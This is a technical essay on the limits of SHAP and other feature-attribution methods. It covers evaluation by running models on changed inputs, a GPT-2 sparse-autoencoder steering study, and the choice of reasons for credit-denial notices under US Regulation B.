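Developers could make an explanation more informative by adding information to it. For example, a gradient alone is uninformative for differentiable functions with a limit on their steepness, but it becomes informative for any of them if it comes with a guarantee that gradients vary only slowly within a stated distance of the input.

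### Whether the test is fair to SHAP

A defender of SHAP can also object, largely correctly, that the method was never meant to measure the effect of small changes. In the step example, 0.4 correctly measures how far the prediction is above the average. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution results have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them, and SHAP's definition includes a comparison with the reference data. SHAP can fail to predict the effect of a 10 per cent move and still divide the difference from the average correctly.

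The objection does not justify the common use of SHAP to predict the effect of changes. A loan applicant may be able to raise their income by 10 per cent, but cannot swap it for the income of a randomly drawn customer. The theorem also applies to larger changes, because the neighbourhood can be any size as long as some of the reference data lie outside it.

Kumar and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that the game-theoretic problem SHAP solves does not match the proposed uses of its solution. They advised against using SHAP except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. One such setting is a linear model with known feature means, because the analyst can convert the scores into slopes.

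The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* warns against "explainability perfectionism", which in its extreme form is the view that people should not rely on explanation methods until someone has perfectly defined what they measure. The post accepts criticisms of SHAP and other methods, but mostly as guidance for research. The warning is reasonable, since an imperfect method can still be useful. But Bilodeau and colleagues ask only that the scores beat random guessing on a specific question, and a simple alternative exists for questions about small changes.

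### Running the model on changed inputs

An analyst can instead change the features and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task precisely, and argue that repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The analyst has to decide which features to change, how far to move them, and how large a change in the output counts.

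A few evaluations may be enough to check a single feature. Suppose the model is Lipschitz-continuous, and moving the feature by one unit changes the output by at most 5. To check the range from 0.1 below the input to 0.1 above it, an analyst can divide the range into ten equal intervals and run the model at the midpoint of each. Every value in the range is within 0.01 of a midpoint, so the analyst knows the output across the range to within 0.05. Doing this for ten features, one at a time, takes 100 evaluations.

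Tree-based models are not Lipschitz-continuous, because their outputs jump at the split points. For these models, one evaluation between each pair of neighbouring split points gives an exact answer.

Testing changes to several features together takes more computation. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any combination of small changes can raise the output by a worthwhile amount, say 2ε. The analyst tries n random combinations and answers yes if at least one raises the output by ε or more. If no combination can raise it by ε, the answer is always no.

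If some combination does raise the output by 2ε, Lipschitz continuity means that nearby combinations must raise it by at least ε. Say these nearby combinations cover a share r of each feature's permitted range. With d features they make up a share rᵈ of all the combinations, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − rᵈ)ⁿ

Bilodeau and colleagues' bound for direct evaluation also relies on Lipschitz continuity. Their example with ten features requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, and their formula gives about 22,000 for a sensitivity of 90 per cent. A share of r = 0.4 gives the same number, because 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001. With the same r, three features would require 35 evaluations and 20 features about 200 million.

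Whether 20,000 evaluations is a lot depends on the alternative. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, compares Kernel SHAP with deleting one feature at a time. For d features, deletion needs d + 1 evaluations, including one for the original input. The audit's version of Kernel SHAP uses at most 512 sets of features and a single reference point. Using more reference rows multiplies the number of evaluations, because Kernel SHAP runs the model for every combination of feature set and row.

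| Method, for one input with ten features | Model evaluations |
|---|---|
| Deleting each feature once | 11 |
| Ten values for each feature, one feature at a time | 100 |
| Kernel SHAP with 512 feature sets and one reference point | about 500 |
| Random joint changes, in Bilodeau and colleagues' example | about 20,000 |
| Kernel SHAP with 1,024 feature sets and 100 reference rows | about 100,000 |

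The Lipschitz guarantees require an upper bound on how steeply the output can change, and analysts rarely know one for a trained network. A bound that is certain to hold may be so high that the guarantees require an impractical number of evaluations. Without a bound, the analyst still knows the exact output at each tested input but could miss a narrow spike between them.

Changing one feature at a time also misses redundancy, as it did with the maximum of two features. To detect redundancy, the analyst would also have to change pairs of features together, which for ten features means 45 more evaluations with one replacement value per feature.

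## Sentiment features inside GPT-2

The earlier examples used SHAP to rank inputs such as income or age. Researchers also use it to rank quantities that a language model computes internally, which they can change while the model runs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, an October 2026 preprint by Xie and Al-Moubayed, compared SHAP scores for these internal features with the effects of changing them. The scores were weakly related to the size of the effects, and the main test found no clear relation to their direction.

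### How the experiment works

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Xie and Al-Moubayed collected the layer 7 activations for sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

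A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It can also turn the features back into activations. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognize. The autoencoder in this study has 32,768 features.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal activations. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to predict a review's label from the feature values at its last token. The linear probe, a logistic regression, classified 76.1 per cent of validation sentences correctly, compared with 73.5 per cent for the neural probe, which had one hidden layer of 32 units. They used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs, with 100 sentences as reference data. The main test covered the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe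 and were active in at least 5 per cent of validation sentences.

Ablation sets a feature to zero, and steering adds a chosen amount to it. After either edit, the autoencoder turns the features back into activations and GPT-2 continues from there. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how far the edit changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The preference is the difference between the two words' logits, the numbers that GPT-2 converts into probabilities. The comparison run, without the edit, also went through the autoencoder, so its reconstruction errors did not count as effects of the edit.

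### Size and direction

In the main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each of the 116 features at the last token. They then computed the rank correlation between the features' scores and effects, once using absolute values to compare size and once keeping the signs to compare direction. They also included two other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients from the previous section and Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient at the input by the input's distance from the reference mean.

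| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × Input, neural probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations of 0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278 differ significantly from zero. SHAP's correlations with size are weak and imprecise. A correlation of 0.256 accounts for less than 7 per cent of the variation in the ranks, and with 116 features its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.42. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no individual result was significant after correction, although draws that small would miss most modest correlations.

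Some of the correlation between SHAP scores and the size of the effects may come from the design of the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each feature in proportion to its typical activation, so features with larger activations got larger pushes. These features also tend to get larger SHAP scores. The probe's weights, which don't include the size of the activations, did not correlate significantly with the size of the effects.

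### Why the average scores lose the direction

The near-zero correlation with direction probably results from the way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores. Instead of averaging absolute scores, as the usual ranking does, they kept the signs and averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, feature j's average score is then

Φⱼ = wⱼ · (mean activation in the 2,000 sentences − mean activation in the 100 reference sentences)

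where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the probe. Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected value of the bracket is zero. The actual value is sampling error, typically about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, and its sign depends on which sentences happened to be in the samples. A feature that always pushes the probe towards "positive" can therefore get a negative average score. Even if GPT-2 responded to every feature exactly as the probe does, these averages could not be expected to predict the direction.

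The same applies to interventional SHAP on any model. Swapping the input and the reference row reverses the sign of every score, so the scores average to zero when both come from the same population. The software for the neural probe only approximates SHAP, but its average scores should have much the same problem.

The size of the average score is still somewhat informative, because sampling error is larger for features with large weights and variable activations. But the average also includes a random factor that the usual mean absolute score would largely avoid, so the usual ranking might have matched the effect sizes better than 0.256.

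The probe's weights predicted direction much better because, like steering, they measure how an output responds to a change in a feature. In a linear probe the weight is the slope, so the correlation of 0.410 compares the probe's response to steering with GPT-2's.

### Scores for single sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP scores for single sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest scores for that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores, ablated each one, and correlated both sets of scores with the effects:

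| Test | Features included | Linear probe: sentence scores | Linear probe: average scores | Neural probe: sentence scores | Neural probe: average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | all | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Size | active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Direction | all | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Direction | active only | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

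With all features included, the sentence scores seem far better than the average scores at ranking effect sizes. But on average only about 23 of the 116 features are active in a sentence, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect because its value is already zero. The average scores are the same for every sentence, so they often rank inactive features near the top. The sentence scores mostly don't, because an inactive feature's value is usually close to its mean.

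Once the test includes only active features, the advantage disappears for the linear probe and reverses for the neural one. The sentence scores had done well largely because they reflected which features were active. They may still contain a little more information, since their correlations with effect size were 0.184 and 0.150 in a separate check that controlled for activation strength.

The sentence scores still match direction better than the average scores do, but their correlations are only 0.144 and 0.094. Most of the gap arises because the average scores tend to have the wrong sign. All 100 sentences shared the same average scores and reference sentences, so one unlucky sample could have produced the same wrong signs throughout. The p-values, which are below 10⁻¹⁴, do not account for this.

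In the linear probe, an active feature's value is usually above its mean, so its sentence score has the same sign as its weight. The sentence scores may contain no other information about direction. Comparing the sentence scores with the weights would show more about SHAP than comparing them with averages whose signs are mostly noise.

### Inserted and deleted words

In ordinary reviews, nobody knows which features ought to matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they would know the cause of any change. They deleted the sentiment word from some sentences that had only one word on a list of sentiment words, and added "it was" and a sentiment word to others that had none. They then checked whether features whose activation had changed received higher attribution scores than randomly chosen features.

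They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than one of the random ones. Chance is 0.5.

| Scores | Inserted word | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Average SHAP | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weights of the probe | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of the deletions, so most had an effect that the scores missed.

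A simpler explanation is the position of the word. The probe reads features only at the last token. An inserted word always comes just before the final full stop, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. SHAP also describes only the features that are active in the sentence it explains, so it leaves out any feature that disappeared with the deleted word. A fairer comparison would insert and delete words at the same positions.

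Even the result for insertions does not show that the scores traced the cause in each sentence. The average scores, which are the same for every sentence, did just as well as the scores for each edited sentence. All the insertions used the same phrase, so the same features may have changed nearly every time. If so, a fixed list of features could have worked just as well.

### Agreement between attribution methods

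For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with each other better than with the measured effects on GPT-2. The rank correlation was 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between Gradient × Input and SHAP. This matters because analysts sometimes trust a ranking more when several methods produce it.

This agreement is unsurprising because the methods explain the same probe, compare inputs with the same 100 reference sentences and use similar arithmetic. Any error from the probe or the reference data will appear in all three methods' results. The methods agree perfectly on the linear probe because they all reduce to the linear formula, but the correlation with direction is still −0.054.

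*Order in the Court* (2021) uses the term "agreement as evaluation" for judging a new method by its correlation with established ones, and argues that this correlation is not an objective test unless the true ranking is known. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that established methods often disagree with each other, especially on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, so a new method has no obvious standard to match.

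Disagreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence of error. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) studies a classifier that detects dementia from speech transcripts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed on the direction of effect for only 11 of the 20 words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, when 10 would be expected by chance. But the two methods compute different quantities, and Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input.

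### The probe and the language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes but measured the effects on GPT-2, because researchers who interpret such features want to learn about the language model. A mismatch can therefore arise because the SHAP scores describe the probe badly or because the probe responds to a feature differently from GPT-2.

For the linear probe, the first source of mismatch is small because, as in any additive model, the SHAP scores for a single sentence equal the average replacement effects. But the probe learned to predict labels that people had given to reviews, while the later layers of GPT-2 use the same activations to predict the next token. Nothing in the training makes them rely on the same features. If the correlation between the probe's weights and GPT-2's responses is only 0.410, much of the mismatch probably comes from differences between the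 two models. Running the probe on the same edited features would separate the two sources.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example of the gap. A model computes the same value twice but uses only the second copy. A probe that reads the first copy predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that copy has no effect on the model. In the earlier example of a copied feature, interventional SHAP gave the unused copy a score of zero because it was explaining the model itself. Here it would be explaining the probe, which depends on the unused copy, so it would give that copy full credit.

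Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2 and three larger language models on eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple addition. For each feature, they compared a linear probe's prediction with the gradient of the language model's own output. They did not test SHAP. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below 50 per cent partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted zero for any feature active only earlier in the text.

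The features that best reveal what a text contains may also differ from those that shape the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features of two of Google's Gemma 2 models for each role and found that few scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly detected patterns in the input, those in late layers mostly promoted particular output words, and those in the middle scored low on both. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested only one layer, a little past the middle of a small model, on one task with two output words, so other layers might give quite different results.

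A study of models that write code has a similar gap and a similar result. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a StarCoder2 model would complete a piece of Java code correctly. The classifier used the attention patterns of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. The researchers then ranked the heads by SHAP score and set the outputs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to zero.

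Switching off many heads with extreme scores made the model fail completely, whereas switching off random heads or heads with scores near zero caused a gradual decline, so the scores did identify influential heads. A positive score meant that a head's pattern was associated with correct completions, but switching off a few heads improved accuracy whether their scores were strongly positive or strongly negative. In the best case, the 15-billion-parameter model gained a net 271 correct answers out of 2,000.

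### Explaining the language model's own output

The gap between probe and model disappears when SHAP explains the language model's output directly. *TabSHAP* (2026) does this for a language model that classifies rows of data written as text. Deleting a row's entries in order of their Shapley-based scores sharply reduced the model's confidence in its original answer on both census and heart disease data.

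*SPEX* (2025) reports a less favourable result for SHAP when it scores the words of longer texts. The paper measures how well a method's scores predict the model's output when parts of the input are masked. SHAP did worse as the number of inputs grew, and LIME did better.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the product of ten features from the first section, deleting any one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, the largest drop a deletion test could show. But subtracting that feature's SHAP score of 0.1 from the output would predict 0.9, so the same scores would do badly in a test of prediction.

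## Reasons given for a credit denial

In the United States, a lender that denies a credit application must tell the applicant the main reasons. When a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender needs a way to identify those reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using a version of SHAP. The notice would then list the top-ranked features, and an applicant may well read them as things to change.

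### The duty to give reasons

The duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, puts it into practice. The agency's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, includes these rules:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender can name only factors that the system scored, and has to name every factor that was a principal reason.
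- The lender must name the true factor, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

The interpretation does not require a particular method for choosing reasons but gives two examples. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. In the other, the lender makes the same comparison with the average among all applicants.

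Both examples suit a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. Because a scorecard is additive, each shortfall equals the factor's interventional SHAP score with the sign reversed, and the examples differ only in their reference data. In a model with interactions, the effect of one factor depends on others, so the lender has to decide how to divide their joint effects.

Recent changes in federal policy have left the duty in place. In 2022 the CFPB stated that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, later guidance warned lenders using such models that they often could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. The agency withdrew both statements in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory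 Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), does not dispute their content.

A final rule that took effect in July 2026 changed Regulation B itself. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that neither the withdrawal nor the new rule changed the official interpretation or the duty to give reasons.

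They also find two purposes in the act's history. Congress expected that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their applications or correct errors.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

The proposal comes from Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, and Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for it. It has four steps:

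1. Group closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Run the model on every mix of the applicant's factors and the reference's factors, and compute each factor's Baseline Shapley score, called its contribution.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

The contributions add up to the difference in log odds of default between the applicant and the reference. Grouping related features avoids some of the impossible inputs that SHAP would otherwise create. For example, if an applicant has two accounts at least 60 days late and the reference has no late accounts, SHAP could combine their separate features into an input with two accounts at least 60 days late but none at least 30 days late.

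Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features. They trained a neural network constrained so that a worse value for any of six features can never lower the predicted risk. The lender denies anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 0.25. The reference profile sets each feature to its 75th percentile and has a probability of 0.016. The table gives the contributions for two denied applicants, with probabilities of 0.294 and 0.858. The last row follows from the threshold, since a probability of 0.25 corresponds to log odds of −1.10.

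| Factor | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balance | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Distance from the reference | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| Distance from approval | 0.22 | 2.90 |

A two-reason notice would list credit age and inquiries for the first applicant, and late payments and credit age for the second. The first applicant missed approval by only 0.22, but the procedure explains a difference about fifteen times as large. A modest improvement in either factor would probably have been enough. For the second applicant, matching the reference on credit age would probably not have been enough, because its contribution of 1.78 is well below the 2.90 needed for approval. The notices would look much the same, and neither applicant could tell from theirs whether improving one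 factor would have been enough.

The grouping affects the numbers as well as the wording. Without it, the second applicant's credit age contributes 1.57 instead of 1.78, even though it is the only feature in its group, and it ranks third, behind two measures of late payment. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a group's contribution is not generally the sum of its features' contributions, so a lender cannot calculate it by adding up the output of ordinary SHAP software. For example, if a model multiplies three features and the input (1,1,1) is compared with a baseline of (0,0,0), each feature contributes 1/3. If the first two form a group, the group and the third feature contribute 1/2 each, so the group contributes less than the 2/3 that its two features contribute in total when treated separately.

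A group of features can also be too broad to serve as a reason. In the same paper's example, a large contribution from revolving credit, such as credit cards, does not show whether the lender should name high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

### A notice that names the wrong factors

Suppose a lender computes a risk score from three factors that can each be 0 or 1, and denies anyone who scores above 3.2:

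s = 3·max(A, B) + 1.4·C

A is a late payment on a credit card, B is a late payment on a car loan, and C is high use of available credit. The applicant has all three problems and the reference has none. The applicant's score is 4.4, and the procedure divides it into contributions of 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.4 for C. A two-reason notice therefore names A and B. But the model's outputs show that C is the only factor that can reverse the denial by itself:

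| Factors changed to 0 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.4 | denied |
| A | 4.4 | denied |
| B | 4.4 | denied |
| C | 3.0 | approved |
| A and B | 1.4 | approved |
| A and C | 3.0 | approved |
| B and C | 3.0 | approved |
| all three | 0 | approved |

The applicant could have got the loan by paying down their cards, but the notice does not mention this. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. A and B rank first because redundant features split the attribution for their joint effect, and half of 3 is more than 1.4. Clearing both late payments listed in the notice would also lead to approval, but the applicant cannot tell from the notice that clearing only one would not be enough.

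Combining A and B into a single late-payment factor would fix this notice. That factor would have a contribution of 3, a two-reason notice would list it with C, and changing either factor would reverse the denial. This fix works only when the redundant features belong under one heading. A model could also treat a late payment and a short time in the current job as redundant, and a lender would have no obvious reason to group those.

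The right factors to name also depend on the threshold. If the lender denied everyone above 2.5 instead of 3.2, changing C alone would leave the applicant at 3.0, still denied. A and B would then be the right factors to name, even though the contributions would be the same as before.

A lender could apply the Shapley formula to the decision instead of the score, counting a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. With a threshold of 3.2, C gets 2/3 and A and B get 1/6 each. With a threshold of 2.5, C gets 0 and A and B get 1/2 each. Each ranking suits its threshold. But these numbers don't show how far the applicant is from approval, and a very small change in the threshold can reorder them.

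### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender might hope to settle which notice is better by testing its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents the model's behaviour for this applicant. But the common tests can conflict. Three that Shanklin and colleagues compare, in a form that replaces features with reference values, are:

- **Infidelity** uses the scores to predict how much the output will fall when some features are replaced, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
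- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the output when the named features are replaced and the others stay. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the output when the named features stay and all the others are replaced. Lower is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two notices in the example differently. Replacing A and B lowers the score from 4.4 to 1.4, while replacing A and C lowers it only to 3.0, so the notice that names A and B ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only A and B leaves a score of 3.0, while keeping only A and C leaves the full 4.4, so the notice that names A and C ranks higher on sufficiency. Of the two pairs, only A and C is enough for a denial, since an applicant with A and B but not C would have been approved.

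The result of an infidelity test depends on which replacements it includes. If it replaces one factor at a time, the true falls are 0, 0 and 1.4. The SHAP contributions predict falls of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4, so their infidelity is (2.25 + 2.25 + 0)/3 = 1.5. A list of the single replacement effects would have an infidelity of 0. If the test instead replaces all three factors together, the SHAP contributions correctly predict a fall of 4.4, so their infidelity is 0. The single effects predict a fall of only 1.4, so theirs is 9.

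Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with one model of four features and three sets of scores. The model's output is 20 for the input being explained, and restoring a feature never lowers it, so the disagreement does not require any strange behaviour. The second and third tests use each explanation's two highest-scoring features:

| Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
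|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins one test. The first predicts every single replacement exactly and comes last on the other two.

Such tests can conflict even when each is computed exactly, so Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that they are noisy measurements of the same quantity. They rewrite eight published tests in a common three-part form: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The tests differ in these parts because an explanation can be interpreted in more than one way. A list of features could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. On this view, people have to decide what an explanation is for before they can choose a test.

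They then work out which test the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly uses. The test replaces a random group of factors and records both the fall in the score and the share of the notice's reasons that were in the group. If the test draws groups with the probabilities given by the Shapley formula, the procedure always picks the notice with the highest correlation between these two numbers. With three factors, the six possible groups are equally likely, and the correlation is 0.45 for the notice that names A and B and 0.40 for the one that names A and C. A lender that used this test to check its notices would always find that the procedure had chosen well, so the choice of test needs a separate justification.

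### What the credit setting settles

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose and rules of the notice support using a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The lender has to explain in the notice why it denied the application instead of approving it, and the first of the CFPB's two example methods compares the applicant with people who barely passed. A close reference also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, rather than how they differ from an ideal customer.

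The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference point on the approval boundary, but the reference in its demonstration has a default probability of 0.016, well below the limit of 0.25. Nair and colleagues regard the closest point on the boundary as the most favourable reference for the applicant, but they note that the boundary is an estimate and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. They also warn about models whose predictions jump, such as decision trees. Two people on either side of a jump can be almost identical and still differ in predicted risk by the full size of the jump.

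In the three-factor example, using applicants who barely qualify as the reference corrects the notice. They all have a score of 3.0, with at least one late payment and no high credit use. The contributions relative to any of these profiles are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1.4 for C.

Their account leaves open how to divide joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization raise the log odds by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5 independently. SHAP assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would not know to check it.

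Ranking factors by the effect of replacing each one alone would fix that notice, but Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend it as a general rule because it gives redundant factors no credit. In the three-factor example, late payments would score zero even though they account for 3 of the applicant's 4.4 points. The regulation requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect among them.

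### Counterfactual SHAP

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research, 2021) develops the idea of a close reference into a full method, meant to help rejected applicants get a different result. For each applicant, the method computes interventional SHAP using as reference data the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would approve. The most similar people are those with the smallest total difference in percentile rank across the features.

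This changes the comparison group from approved customers in general to approved customers in a similar position. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage is compared with others like them rather than with homeowners who have had accounts for decades. A feature can count in an applicant's favour relative to the whole training set and still be one of the main differences between them and similar people the model approves.

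SHAP scores alone don't give a direction of change, so the method adds one for each feature. It suggests an increase if the approved neighbours' average is higher than the applicant's value, and a decrease if it is lower.

To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulate how applicants might act on an explanation. Each applicant changes only the few features with the highest positive scores, moving each in the suggested direction. The applicant splits the effort among these features either in proportion to their scores or at random, and continues in a straight line until the model approves the application. Effort is the total change in percentile rank, so moving one feature from the 40th to the 60th percentile counts as 0.2. A better explanation leads to approval with less effort.

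The experiments used XGBoost models trained on home equity loans, LendingClub loans and wine quality ratings, with up to 4,000 rejected test cases from each dataset. They compared counterfactual SHAP with SHAP using three other kinds of reference data: the whole training set, the training cases with the opposite label, and the training cases with the opposite prediction. Compared with each alternative, on all three datasets, counterfactual SHAP more often required less effort from the simulated applicants than more. Its advantage tended to grow with the number of features the applicant could change. The simulated applicants' final inputs were also closer to real data. The result held for both ways of splitting the effort and for a second way of measuring it.

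However, the test favours the new method in two ways. Counterfactual SHAP sets the direction in which to change each feature separately for each applicant, but the other versions had to use one direction per feature for everyone, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better directions rather than a better ranking. The method also picks its neighbours by the same percentile distance that is the test's main measure of how much an applicant must change. Giving every version the same directions would isolate the effect of the reference data.

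The reported figure is the percentage of cases won minus the percentage lost, so it does not show how much smaller the winning changes were. No real applicants took part, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that people's responses to explanations are hard to predict and may vary a great deal with context.

Redundant factors can still cause problems, because the method changes the reference data but keeps the Shapley formula. Suppose half of the approved neighbours in the three-factor example have both of the late payments but low credit use, and the other half have high credit use but no late payments. The contributions are 0, 0 and 1.4 against the first half and 1.5, 1.5 and 0 against the second. They average 0.75, 0.75 and 0.7, so a notice that gives two reasons would again list A and B.

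### Accounting for a decision or helping to change it

A close reference helps applicants, but it can work against the notice's other purpose, discouraging discrimination. Suppose a model adds 3 points for living in a certain neighbourhood and 1.4 for high credit use, and the lender again denies anyone above 3.2. An applicant with both has a score of 4.4. The people who barely qualify live in the same neighbourhood and have low credit use, for a score of 3.0. With them as the reference, the applicant's neighbourhood contributes 0, so the notice lists only credit use.

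That notice gives the applicant sound advice but leaves out the neighbourhood's effect, which is the larger part of the score. An applicant with the same credit use from elsewhere would have been approved. Comparing the applicant with averages over all applicants, as in the CFPB's second example method, would reveal this effect as long as enough applicants live elsewhere. The argument for a close reference is therefore weaker than Shanklin and colleagues suggest, at least when the notice has to show why the applicant was denied as well as help them.

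An accurate reason may also give the applicant no useful advice. Credit age contributed most to the first Wells Fargo applicant's score and fairly explains it, but the applicant can only increase it by waiting. A lender that named only factors within the applicant's control would risk omitting a principal reason, which the CFPB's interpretation forbids.

A lender does not have to rely on one ranking for both purposes. With five factors, Baseline Shapley already runs the model on all 32 combinations of the applicant's and the reference's values. Those outputs also show which changes, alone or together, would reverse the denial, so the lender does not need to run the model again. In the three-factor example, the applicant could reverse the denial by either reducing their credit use or clearing both late payments. The lender could list all three factors in the notice without exceeding the four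 reasons that the CFPB considers useful, and could add which of them have to change together.
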